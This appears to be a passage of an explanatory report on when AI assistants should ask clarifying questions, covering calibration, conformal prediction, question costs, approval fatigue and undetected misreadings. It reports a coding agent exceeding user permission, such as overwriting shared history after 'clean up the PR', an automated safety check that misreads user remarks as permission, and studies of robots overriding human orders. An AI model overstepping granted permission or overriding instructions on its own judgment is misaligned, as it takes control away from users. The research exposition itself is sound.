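Models have greatly overestimated the chance that their own work is correct. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had coding agents attempt 100 difficult software tasks. A second agent running the same model then read each finished solution and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
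|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Later models solve more of these tasks, which would narrow the gap between predicted and actual success even if their predictions stayed the same. But *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) had already found the same pattern. It asked models from three families to predict their success on 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting them, and every model overestimated its success. Most did predict better than chance which tasks they would solve.

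Kaddour and colleagues also told the reviewing agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate. This cut the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2 Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. With the GPT model, the instruction lowered estimates for good and bad solutions about equally, so a simple numerical correction would have worked better. With the other two models tested, it lowered estimates more for solutions that failed, although 100 tasks are too few to rule out chance.

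An assistant could try the same thing with a request. Before reporting a p for the old folder, it could look for reasons why the user might have meant "everything", such as an earlier message about clearing the whole disk. The experiment on code doesn't show that this would work for readings, but it would take little effort to try.

### What happens when the question is ambiguous

A model that is good at judging its facts can still be bad at noticing that it has misunderstood. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tested this with 539 sets of three matched questions: a clear one with one answer, one with several acceptable answers, and one with a crucial detail missing. The instructions for writing the third kind give an example in which a question about a language spoken in the Jammu region becomes one about a language spoken "in that region".

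The study applied 16 measures of uncertainty to five models. On clear questions, GPT-4.1's stated confidence had a discrimination score, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, of 0.921. The score fell to 0.662 when half the questions were ambiguous and any definite answer to an ambiguous one counted as wrong. Models were typically less uncertain about their answers to ambiguous questions than about their wrong answers to clear ones. They settled on one interpretation and then judged the answer as if the question had specified it. A smaller test with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 showed a similar decline.

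The models almost never asked what the question meant. The highest rate was 3.5%, and three of the five never asked. The prompt discouraged asking, because it told them to reply in one sentence and provide only the answer. The finding about confidence is harder to attribute to the prompt, though its wording may have contributed. The researchers asked for the probability that the model's guess was correct, not that it had understood the question.

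For the old folder, a developer should ask the assistant how likely the user is to want today's file kept, rather than how likely its plan is to be right, because the first question at least makes clear which reading is in doubt.

### Sampling several readings

Another method is to run the model several times and count how often each result appears. If seven of ten runs delete the recent file and three spare it, the assistant can take 0.3 as its estimate of p. The theory in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) predicts that such frequencies will usually be calibrated for a base model (one not yet trained further to become an assistant), provided the model can tell in advance how likely each kind of answer is. Neither condition is safe to assume for an assistant that reasons at length before acting.

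Sampling finished answers also has the weakness that *Why Don't You Know?* exposed. If the model interprets an ambiguous request the same way every time, all ten runs agree and the request looks clear.

Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Clarify When Necessary*, get around this by sampling what the user might have meant. Their method, INTENT-SIM, works as follows:

1. The model writes one clarifying question about the request.
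2. It plays the user and answers that question ten times, with some randomness.
3. A second model groups answers that mean the same thing.
4. The share of answers in each group serves as the probability of that reading.
5. The program computes the entropy of these shares, a measure of how evenly they are spread.

For instance, someone asks how many Grammy Awards Whitney Houston has, and the clarifying question is whether they mean awards won or nominations. Four-fifths of the simulated users mean awards won, which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits. When the request is to translate "There, on the trunk", the simulated users split 60 to 40 between the back of a car and a storage chest, which gives 0.97 bits. The translation is closer to the 1 bit of an even split, so it is the better candidate for a clarifying question.

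Zhang and Choi tested INTENT-SIM with GPT-3 and Llama 2 models on question answering, translation and judging whether one sentence follows from another. If the system could ask about only 10% of the requests, choosing them at random would achieve 10% of the improvement from asking about all of them. INTENT-SIM achieved between 6% and 24%, depending on the model and task. It was at best modestly better than chance at picking out the requests where an answer would help, with discrimination between 0.50 (chance) and 0.63. Newer models may imitate users better.

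A developer can adapt the grouping step to sort answers by action, so that answers leading to the same deletion count together even if the simulated users give different reasons.

Entropy is a poor guide to what the assistant should do, because it is the same whether three or seven in ten simulated users want the recent file kept. The decision rule instead uses that share, along with the losses, so the assistant asks at three in ten and keeps the file at seven in ten.

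Ten samples are also far too few when the threshold is close to certainty. Suppose 95% of simulated users would want the autosaved copies deleted. All ten samples will agree about 60% of the time, and the assistant will conclude that it is certain. It would need about 300 unanimous answers to be reasonably confident that the share is above 99%, and those answers would still come from simulated users rather than the real one.

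### Separating the request from the action

If an agent reports only one confidence score at each step, a low score may mean that the task is hard or that the request is unclear. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, has the agent report two ratings instead. Before choosing an action, the agent rates the uncertainty of the request from 0 (the goal is fully specified) through 0.5 (the request leaves open at least one choice on which the user probably has a preference) to 1 (critical details are missing). It then chooses an action and rates its confidence that the action will help. If the first rating is 0.5 or more, the agent must ask for clarification.

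Matsnev tested five models in a simulated online shop and a simulated household, with 100 tasks in each. He removed details from half of the tasks, so "put a mug on the desk" might become "put a mug somewhere". He scored the agents with F1, which is high only if an agent asks about most of the incomplete tasks and rarely about the complete ones. In the shop, the average F1 rose from 0.18 for agents that reported a single confidence figure to 0.46. In the household, it rose from 0.39 to 0.68.

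These gains are large, but some of them may come from the new method's firmer prompt rather than the separate rating. That prompt told the agent to be meticulous and said that it must ask above the threshold, whereas the other prompt said only that it should seek clarification if the goal was ambiguous. Results also varied widely between models. In the shop, GPT-5.1 asked about only a tenth of the incomplete tasks even with the new method. The extra reporting also slightly reduced task success, which averaged 27.0% across all the benchmarks, against 28.6% with the simplest prompt.

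The action confidence scores were badly calibrated. GPT-5.1 was overconfident on every benchmark, with a calibration error between 0.24 and 0.66. Matsnev concludes that such scores can help rank attempts but need correction before they can be used as probabilities.

A request rating of 0.5 means that the user left something open, not that there is an even chance of a misreading, so the rating isn't a probability and can't replace p. It may also miss the cases that matter most for departures. "Delete everything in the folder called old" leaves nothing open, and an agent could properly rate it 0 while suspecting that the user had forgotten about today's file. An assistant needs to ask both whether the instruction is complete and whether the user meant it.

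### Conformal prediction

The methods so far produce a number that may not be calibrated. Conformal prediction starts from uncalibrated numbers and uses past cases to set a cutoff with a known error rate. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) used it to build KnowNo, a system for robots that take instructions worded like everyday speech.

Suppose a developer has 99 past requests for which the right reading is known, and wants the right reading to be on the assistant's list at least 90% of the time. The developer proceeds as follows:

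1. For each past request, note the probability the assistant gave to the right reading, and subtract it from 1. A high score means the assistant was badly surprised.
2. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest. In general, with N examples and an error target of ε, this is the score at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Say it is 0.7.
3. For a new request, keep every reading whose score is at most 0.7, which means every reading with a probability of at least 0.3.
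4. If one reading is left, act on it. If more than one is left, ask.

A new request has three candidate readings, with probabilities of 0.62, 0.31 and 0.07. Two of them reach 0.3, so the assistant asks the user which of those two they meant and leaves out the third.

The method works because the new request is the same kind of case as the other 99. If the developer ranked its score with theirs, it would be equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions, so it has a 90% chance of landing in the first 90. This holds even if the assistant's probabilities are poor, but then the cutoff becomes more lenient, more readings pass, and the assistant asks more often.

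In KnowNo, a language model proposes four possible actions, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". One test gave a kitchen robot instructions such as "place the bowl in the microwave" when there were two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. With a target success rate of 85%, the robot ended up with the right plan 87% of the time and asked for help in 67% of trials. A simpler method needed help in 81% of trials to do as well, and a robot that never asked had the right plan 62% of the time. When the researchers replaced the language model with GPT-3.5, which was biased toward some answer letters regardless of their content, the system still met the target but asked for help in 86% of trials.

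The guarantee holds only if new requests come from the same source as the calibration examples and people answer the robot's questions correctly. A cutoff based on office workers tidying folders, for example, may fail for a system administrator.

Even when these conditions hold, the guarantee applies to the average over similar cases, not to any particular case. If 90 of every 100 requests are routine and ten resemble the old folder, an assistant could get every routine request right and all ten of the others wrong, and still meet a 90% target. Ren and colleagues use a stricter version, with 400 examples, that allows for chance in which examples the developer collected, but its guarantee is still an average over new requests.

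The error target has to reflect the stakes too. If a wrong deletion loses 50 units, a 10% error rate on requests like "delete the drafts" loses an average of 5 units per request, while asking every time would lose only half a unit. The target for such requests should therefore be below 1%, but 1% is the strictest target the method can handle with only 99 examples. When a mistake loses just one unit, a 10% target is needlessly strict.

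A single error target also treats all mistakes alike. Suppose the assistant gives "delete everything" a probability of 0.9 and "keep today's file" 0.1. With a cutoff of 0.3, only "delete everything" remains, so the assistant deletes today's file without asking, although under the decision rule it would ask first. A developer can reduce this problem by calibrating destructive actions separately with a lower error target, or by using the corrected probabilities in the decision rule instead of a cutoff.

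### When overriding an order helps

A well-founded estimate of what someone wants can be a better guide than what they ask for. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proves this for a simple model, then shows how easily relying on an estimate can turn out worse than following the request.

In the model, a person repeatedly orders a robot to take one of several actions. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features, and only the person knows the weights. The person tends to order good actions but sometimes makes mistakes, more often small ones than large ones. The robot estimates the weights from all the orders it has received, then takes the action that looks best under its estimate, whether or not the person ordered it. Milli and colleagues define the autonomy advantage as the average extra value this produces compared with always obeying.

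If the robot has a correct model and makes the best use of the evidence, this advantage is never negative. It is zero only if the person never slips, and then the best robot always obeys. The more often the person slips, the more the robot can eventually gain, but the slower it learns, because careless orders are weaker evidence of what the person wants. Similarly, an assistant that has watched a user clean out forty folders might have learned that the user's "everything" never includes a file from the same day.

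The advantage can disappear when the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose an assistant describes files only by age and size, and has learned that its user deletes anything more than a year old. The user then tells it to keep a contract from 2023. No preference about age or size explains both this order and the earlier ones, so the assistant concludes that the user made a mistake and deletes the contract. If its model had included document type, the assistant could have explained the order and would probably have obeyed.

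In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose model of human preferences left out relevant features obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. When the model instead included irrelevant features, the robots obeyed more than necessary but still gained in the end. A developer who is unsure what users care about should therefore include too many considerations rather than too few.

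They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys all of its first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether an estimate of the person's preferences based on that order alone would have led it to the same action. With a complete model and a suitable method of estimation, the answer should nearly always be yes, since almost any sensible order is the best one for some set of preferences. If the answer is often no, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should go on obeying. In the simulations, robots that ran this test did better than the others when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

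Unlike the robot in this model, an assistant can usually ask questions, but it may not see any need to ask if it is missing a consideration. Its probabilities add up to 1 over the readings it has thought of, so if the right one isn't among them, it can be 99.9% sure of a wrong one. Ren and colleagues' "option not listed here" helps only if the model gives that option a realistic probability. A developer could instead reserve a fixed share of the probability, such as 2%, for readings the assistant hasn't considered. That would cap its confidence about the autosaved copies at 98%, so it would always ask before deleting them, but it could still spare the recent file without asking whenever it was more than 50% sure.

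## What a clarifying question costs and when it is needed

An assistant that is unsure how to read an instruction can ask, provided the answer is worth more than what the user loses by being asked. The folder examples set that loss, k, at half a unit, which suits a quick question to someone at their desk. For other users it can be several times higher, and repeated questions can also make people worse at answering them.

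### What makes up the cost

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) assigns separate penalties to notifying a person, to the time the person spends answering, and to each period the task waits. In the model, the person has a fixed probability *a* of being available in each period, so a question waits 1/*a* periods on average.

Suppose the interruption accounts for 0.2 of the half unit, and reading and answering the question for 0.3. If the user looks at messages in only one hour out of eight, the average wait is eight hours. If each hour of delay loses another 0.1 units, k rises from 0.5 to 1.3. An answer is worth at most 0.98 units in both folder cases, which is less than k, so the assistant shouldn't wait for one and should decide as if nobody could answer.

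The delay matters only if work stops. An assistant with other work to do can ask, keep working, and perhaps get the answer before it needs it, which brings k back to 0.5. Wang and colleagues prove that having other work can be a reason to ask sooner. In their example, an agent buying supplies for a manager doesn't know the longest acceptable delivery time, which may be in the records of earlier orders. The agent should ask the manager immediately if it has prices to calculate while it waits, but search the records first if it has nothing else to do.

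They also recommend that an agent keep searching after asking, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. In one of their numerical cases, this option lowers the total cost slightly, from 3.60 to 3.55, even though the manager answers 75% of the time instead of 50%, so counting questions is a poor way to judge an assistant.

A question also takes up a manager's attention, which other agents may need. If two agents are stuck and their manager is available half the time, the one answered second waits two extra periods on average. Wang and colleagues show that no score calculated for each question separately can always put a queue in the best order, because that order depends on what else is waiting.

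### Measuring the burden on the user

Half a unit is an invented figure, and the real one is hard to measure. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) built a penalty score that adds one point for each question, up to one more if it is hard to read, and up to one more if it was not worth asking. A question is not worth asking if, for example, the user has already answered it or the agent could have looked up the answer. A language model does the scoring.

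To check the measure, two annotators compared 60 pairs of conversations that contained equal numbers of questions. When they expressed a preference, they judged the conversation with the higher score to be more tiring 75% of the time. The number of words in the questions predicted their judgments little better than chance (57%), while the score for whether the questions were worth asking did almost as well as the full measure (74%). People apparently mind pointless questions more than long ones, although the annotators were reading other people's conversations, and someone with a deadline might mind length more.

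Zhang and colleagues then capped the number of questions that eight models could ask while handling customer service and shopping tasks for simulated users. A cap of three reduced the burden by 36% and the task score by 2.8 points out of 100. A cap of one reduced the burden by 73% and the task score by 7.1 points. Questions beyond the third raised the task score by only about two points for each point of burden they added. A developer could use that ratio to set k by finding out whether users would accept a task score two points lower to avoid one more question.

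Models differed greatly in how much asking questions improved their scores. On telephone support tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per task and scored 5.5 points higher than when it asked none. OpenAI's much newer GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 questions per task and scored 31.9 points higher.

A clarifying question can also make the user less careful with the answer that follows. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday decisions to make with an assistant, such as choosing a smart lock that someone could install within a week. Half first answered two clarifying questions, such as whether they would install the lock themselves. Two of the three recommendations each participant saw broke a stated requirement, such as the one-week deadline.

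The participants who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time checking the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including the faulty ones. They were more likely to miss an error in a part of the decision that a question had covered than in other parts. Some of this may be due to the recommendations themselves, which Zheng and colleagues tailored to the answers. Either way, if an assistant asks about the old folder and misunderstands the reply, the user may no longer check what it deleted.

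### How often agents stop to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is the largest study of how often agents and people interrupt each other. It analyzes about 500,000 sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and a sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that other companies had built on Claude. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or sending a message. Anthropic could follow whole Claude Code sessions but could see the other agents' tool calls only one at a time. Claude classified the data from both sources because privacy rules kept the staff from reading the sessions.

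Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and the gap widened as tasks became more complex. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Experienced users were more likely than new users to let it run without approving each action, but they also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5%.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
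|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To get missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
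| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only 13% of the stops were mainly to clarify what the request meant, though offering a choice between approaches may sometimes serve the same purpose. People most commonly interrupt to supply context or a correction, often because the agent has gone ahead without something it needed. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions, but the counts don't show whether it does.

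In the sample of single actions, 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions would need about four confirmations if it asked only before irreversible ones, instead of 500 if it asked every time. But nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where an agent may edit the same file dozens of times and each edit counts as reversible. An assistant that mostly writes to customers would have a much higher share of irreversible actions. Judging each action separately also misses cases like the clinic's deleted records, where the harm came from an earlier step.

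### Approval fatigue

Claude Code originally asked for permission before every command and file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts and warns of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

The 93% approval rate is weak evidence of fatigue. If ten in every thousand prompts are for dangerous commands, a user who reads every prompt and refuses those ten still approves 99%, close to the 100% approved by a user who reads nothing. Measuring attention requires knowing which prompts users should have refused.

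Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes such a test, which the company ran later in the year with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

That decline is consistent with fatigue, but fatigue explains only part of the failure, since five in six testers approved the command even when they had seen few prompts. Many may have skipped the prompts or failed to recognize the danger. They also had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer with a live database. Anthropic was promoting an alternative to manual approval at the time, which is a reason for caution, but the effect is large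 enough to be hard to dismiss.

When one answer in twenty was careless and there was a one in five chance that the user wanted the recent file kept, sparing it was already slightly better than asking. If a user who wants the file kept would approve its deletion 86.4% of the time, as the testers did with dangerous commands, asking has an expected loss of 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.864 × 50, or about 9.1 units, which is barely better than the loss of 10 from deleting the file without asking.

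By August 2026 the approval rate for permission prompts had reached 97%, but users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. A plan contains more to disagree with than a single command does, so some of this difference would exist even if users read both with equal care. Still, the difference suggests that users consider occasional, substantive questions carefully, and that developers can help preserve this attention by cutting routine prompts.

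Anthropic has since made an automated check the default for most Claude Code users. A second model reviews risky actions in place of the user, and it blocked 89% of the commands shown to the testers. The check is less reliable at interpreting what users have agreed to. In an earlier evaluation, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checking model identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, when one user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), the model treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

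### When a question is unnecessary

A question is worth asking only if some answer would change what the assistant does, so the assistant can sometimes rule out a question without estimating any probabilities. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for doing this, in which the assistant lists the readings that the request allows and finds the acceptable actions under each.

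- If some action is acceptable under every reading, it takes that action.
- If each reading has an acceptable action but no action suits them all, it asks the question that would decide between them.
- If the request is impossible as it stands, it proposes the smallest permitted change that would make it possible.

Suppose a group is choosing an apartment and hasn't said whether it cares more about light or quiet. If the same apartment is best either way, the assistant should choose it without asking. If no apartment meets both the budget and the limit on commuting time, asking about light and quiet is pointless, and the assistant should propose a change such as raising the budget by $50.

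The test had 4,320 prompts about apartments, meetings, allocating objects and matching pairs. Half the tasks called for action, and each was paired with a similar task that called for a question or a changed constraint. GPT-6 Astra chose the right kind of response 92.57% of the time. Of its 321 errors, 303 were on tasks where it should have acted, so it got about 14% of those tasks wrong and fewer than 1% of the others. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 had the same tendency, with 468 of its 551 errors on tasks that called for action.

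The models were evidently better at detecting missing information than at determining whether it mattered. Their decisions also depended on how the prompt described the required answer. On a subset of 2,160 tasks, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy was 92.6% with the original wording. It rose to 94.6% when the prompt spelled out the permitted decisions and what each had to contain, and to 97.6% when the model also had to supply evidence, such as a suitable action under each possible preference. Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy rose from 85.7% to 90.6% and then 94.2%. Formatting mistakes can't explain GPT-6 Astra's improvement, because the scoring program could already read all of its replies.

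This result suggests an easy way to avoid unnecessary questions. Before asking, an assistant can write down what it would do under each reading and drop the question if the actions are the same. This was easier in the puzzles than it usually is, because each prompt listed the possibilities, while an assistant with a real request has to think of them itself.

The rule by Li and colleagues also ignores how likely each reading is, so a reading with a probability of one in a thousand can force a question just as one with even odds can. A developer could exclude very unlikely readings, but choosing the cutoff would require the probabilities and losses used in the decision rule. The rule also treats every action as either acceptable or not, although moving the old folder to the trash is somewhere in between.

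Many questions are unnecessary because the answer is already available. Zhang and colleagues had agents check each proposed question against a record of the user's earlier replies and the agents' own findings. With the same cap on questions, this reduced the burden by a further 13% with little loss in task score. When the agents reviewed their questions without the record, they dropped good and bad ones alike.

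### Choosing the question

When several questions are possible, one standard method is to choose the one with the highest expected information gain. This is the amount by which the answer should reduce the assistant's uncertainty, with uncertainty measured as entropy:

expected information gain = entropy now − average entropy after the answer

Suppose a user with two clients writes, "Email the report to the client," and the report exists as a PDF and as a Word file. If the four combinations of client and file are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. Asking "Which client?" leaves two equally likely combinations, or 1 bit of entropy, so the answer provides 1 bit of information. Asking "Do you mean the PDF, to the first client?" identifies the right combination a quarter of the time and otherwise leaves three, or 1.58 bits. On average, 1.19 bits remain, so the answer provides only 0.81 bits.

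The method helps avoid such narrow guesses, but it doesn't account for the stakes. Asking "PDF or Word?" also gains 1 bit. If sending the report to the wrong client loses 50 units and sending it in the wrong format loses 1, learning the right client is worth 25 units and learning the right format half a unit. An assistant should therefore rank its questions by how much they reduce the expected loss, and use information gain only when it can't estimate the losses.

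Calculating a question's information gain exactly means averaging over every goal a user might have, which is impossible for open-ended requests. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) instead train a model to ask good questions. The true goal is known during training, so they can reward each question by how much a simulated user's reply raises the probability the model assigns to that goal. Asking nothing earns zero. The simulated user reveals details only in response to specific questions, so the model can't earn rewards by asking vague ones.

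In a comparison by Deng and colleagues, a small untrained model asked 4.2 questions per task and lowered the success rate of the agent it was helping from 15.4% to 14.9%. After training, it asked 1.3 questions and raised the success rate to 17.8%. When they instead rewarded questions that another model judged well written, the success rate fell to 13.2%. The differences are small and the success rates are low, but the results are a reason not to train assistants on how good their questions sound.

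### Do questions recover what is missing?

On large projects, assistants seem to ask too few questions, or to ask about the wrong things, although the evidence so far might suggest that they ask too much. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) based 100 programming tasks on freelance jobs on Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. A coding agent received an incomplete request and could ask a simulated client, who knew the full requirements, any number of questions. It then had to build the software without further help, and passed only if the software met every test.

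| Share of tasks passed | No questions | Questions allowed | Full requirements given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Questions clearly help, and in these two models they closed between half and two-thirds of the gap. But across all nine models tested, the agents stopped asking when the client had fully disclosed, on average, only 34% to 54% of the requirements missing from the request. GPT-6 Astra, the best overall, still failed 33 of the 100 tasks. The client was also unusually helpful. It never stopped answering, and a supervising model checked its replies for mistakes before the agent saw them.

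These results are compatible with the needless questions in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, where the prompt made the missing information obvious and the difficulty was seeing that it didn't matter. When a client forgets to mention refunds, nothing in the request shows that information is missing, so the agent has to think of refunds before it can ask about them. An assistant can easily ask a needless question and miss a necessary one on the same job, for example by asking about the color of a button but not about who may cancel an order.

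### Timing and batching

The answer to a clarifying question helps less the later it arrives. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* gave agents the missing information at fixed points during a task. On one set of tasks, when the goal was unclear, the agents' success rate over three attempts was 0.78 if the information came a tenth of the way through, 0.50 at three-tenths, and 0.39 at seven-tenths, about the same as with no information (0.40). Information about which data to use still helped somewhat until about halfway. When it came at nine-tenths, the agents did worse (0.25) than without it (0.33), perhaps because they tried to rework something nearly finished. The samples were small and the models date from 2025, but questions about a task's purpose evidently should come at the start.

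*SWE-Clar* also favors asking early. When agents could keep asking questions while they wrote the software, GPT-5.6 Luna's pass rate fell from 49% to 26%, and GLM-5.3 Flash's fell from 39% to 13%. *SWE-Clar* suggests that the agents confused requirements with earlier assumptions that the client had since corrected. Stronger models may be better at keeping track of such corrections.

Early questions are also easier to combine in one message. With the figures above, asking five questions separately would lose 2.5 units, while asking them together would lose 1.7, because the user is interrupted only once. The user also waits for the assistant once instead of five times. In the email example, the question about format is worth half a unit, which barely justifies a separate message. Adding it to a message that already asks about the client loses only 0.3 units, so it is worth including.

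Batching questions has limits. A user who faces twelve questions may answer the easy ones and skim the most consequential one, so the assistant should put that one first and leave out anything it can safely assume. Some questions also depend on earlier answers. For example, the assistant should find out whether a shop gives refunds before asking about the layout of its refund page. The agents in *SWE-Clar* had instructions to group closely related questions and to avoid opening with a general questionnaire. An assistant also shouldn't delay an urgent question to batch it with others.

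### When nobody answers

A cautious assistant can be useless when the user is away. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that under the original permission settings, users couldn't start a large task and walk away, because the agent would soon stop for approval. Before asking a question, the assistant needs to plan what it will do if the user doesn't reply.

An assistant should not count silence as consent. In *Nexus* (2026), a system for running agents across different devices, each question has a time limit, and an expired question "is not approval". Steps that don't need the answer can continue. *AutoSwarm* (2026), which coordinates groups of agents, keeps an expired question open and passes it to the responsible agent's supervisor, along with the original objective and the available evidence. The supervisor can seek an answer elsewhere or reassign the work. Anthropic's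 Claude Code shuts down if it is running without a screen on which to ask and the automated check has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in total.

Shutting down is reasonable after repeated attempts at risky actions, but it is too drastic for one unanswered question about a folder. *AgentHabit* (2026), which classifies how agents behave on everyday tasks, distinguishes between asking and waiting, asking and proceeding, proceeding on stated or unstated assumptions, and leaving out the affected part without explanation. With the old folder, asking and proceeding means deleting the undisputed files and leaving today's file for later. If the user doesn't reply, the thresholds for a user who can't answer apply to that file.

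The assistant can word its question so that a late or missing reply does less harm. If it asks "Shall I delete today's file as well?", the work stays unfinished until the user replies. If it says "I've deleted everything except the file you edited today. Tell me if you want that gone too", a user who is happy with the result can ignore the message, and one who comes back a week later still has the file.

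## Misreadings nobody notices and the disclosure of assumptions

If an assistant wrongly keeps today's file when deleting the contents of the old folder, the mistake is safe partly because the user will see the file there. Many other wrong departures from an instruction's wording leave no sign that the user could notice.

Suppose the secretary of a sports club tells an assistant, "Remove the duplicates from the members' list." Taken literally, duplicates are entries that match in every field. The assistant also merges entries that share a name and address but have different emails, since most of these belong to one person with two accounts. But John Ward of Mill Lane lives with his son, who is also called John Ward, and the merge removes the son's entry. The secretary could restore it in a minute from an earlier version of the list, but nobody notices that it is gone. The son gets no renewal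 notice, and in the spring he finds that he has lost his place in the club.

The detection probability, d, is the chance that someone notices a misreading while there is still time to repair it. Let r now stand for the loss from repairing the mistake (in the section on reversibility it was the chance that an undo works), and let H be the loss if the mistake stands. The loss from a wrong departure is then:

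c_D = d·r + (1 − d)·H

Suppose the loss is 2 units for restoring the entry, 100 for a lapsed membership, and 1 for asking a busy volunteer a question. If the chance d that a wrong merge is noticed is 0.99, its expected loss c_D is 2.98, and the assistant can merge the entries without asking when its confidence is above 1 − 1/2.98, or about 0.66. If d is 0.5, c_D is 51 and the threshold rises to 0.98, even though the loss from restoring the entry is the same.

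Of those 51 units, 50 come from mistakes nobody notices. Making the repair twice as easy would lower c_D only to 50.5, while raising d from 0.5 to 0.6 would lower it to 41.2.

The value of d also depends on how long the change can be undone, since a mistake noticed after that can't be repaired. Suppose there is a 10% chance each week that someone spots the missing entry. If the program keeps old versions for four weeks, d is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34. If it keeps them for twelve weeks, d is about 0.72, even though the weekly chance is still 10%.

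When following the literal wording is a mistake, the user may not notice. A user who forgot about the recent file expects an empty folder and finds one, so nothing looks wrong. If the assistant spares the file, the user can see it in the folder. However, doing less than the instruction says is not always this visible. If the club wants to invite every member to a dinner and the assistant skips those who look inactive, the skipped members won't know they should have been invited.

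### Detection scores in engineering

Engineers score detection separately in failure mode and effects analysis, a method for ranking the ways a product or process can go wrong. They give each fault three scores from 1 to 10, for its severity, its frequency, and how hard it is to detect before it does harm. A fault that existing checks would almost certainly catch gets a detection score of 1, and one they would almost certainly miss gets 10. Multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number. The wrong merge might score 7 × 3 × 9 = 189, and a misspelled column heading 2 × 5 × 1 = 10.

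Multiplying the scores is crude because they are only ranks. When d falls from 0.99 to 0.5, the chance of missing a mistake grows fiftyfold, but the detection score might only go from 2 to 6. A fault with scores of 10, 2 and 3 also gets the same product as one with scores of 3, 4 and 5, even if the first could kill somebody. In 2019 the American and German car industry bodies replaced the product with a table that gives severity the most weight. The formula for c_D avoids both problems, but it requires actual estimates of d and H.

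An assistant can still borrow the step before the scoring, in which the team names the check that would catch each fault. The club's treasurer might find the missing member in time when matching payments to names in January, but the son's own complaint in the spring would be too late. If the assistant can't name a check that would work in time, it should assume that d is close to zero.

### Mistakes that later work builds on

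Cuadron and Gupta (2026) found in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* that returning to the same code over a long project seldom helps coding agents catch their early mistakes. They turned the histories of 140 open-source projects into 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests and gave them to ten agents, each running a different model. Each request started a new conversation, and the agent worked on the code left from the previous request. Hidden tests checked the code after each request, but the agents never learned the results.

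The agents completed 95% of requests given singly, but only 51% of the chains ended with every test passing. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 67% of the chains. By the end, the agents had repaired only 14% to 33% of failing tests, depending on the model. If the detection probability for the members' list were in that range, the assistant would need a confidence of more than 0.985 to merge entries without asking.

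An uncorrected mistake also makes later requests more likely to fail.

| Requests completed, by number of earlier requests still failing | None | One | Two | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.5% | 93.6% | 91.9% | 78.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.9% | 89.4% | 78.3% | 69.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.1% | 87.1% | 79.9% | 79.1% |

Some of this decline would have happened anyway, because difficult requests tend to follow one another. To control for this, Cuadron and Gupta gave agents the requests that followed a mistake, but started them from the human developers' correct code. The agents then failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often. H therefore grows with everything that people or agents build on the mistake.

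Most of these failures were probably not misreadings. The tests compared the code with a written specification, not with what a user had in mind, and nearly every model failed most often by breaking something the request had not touched. But misreadings should be at least as hard for an agent to catch, because an agent that misunderstands a requirement will write tests based on the same misunderstanding, and its code will pass them. Even across all kinds of failure, the agents' own tests barely reduced the chance of a miss.

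Having a second model review the work would be a convenient way to raise d, but the ten models were poor reviewers. Each judged 2,180 finished pieces of work, half of them wrong, and on average the models were right 53% of the time. Seven accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong pieces. The other three, all from OpenAI, were stricter but rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct ones.

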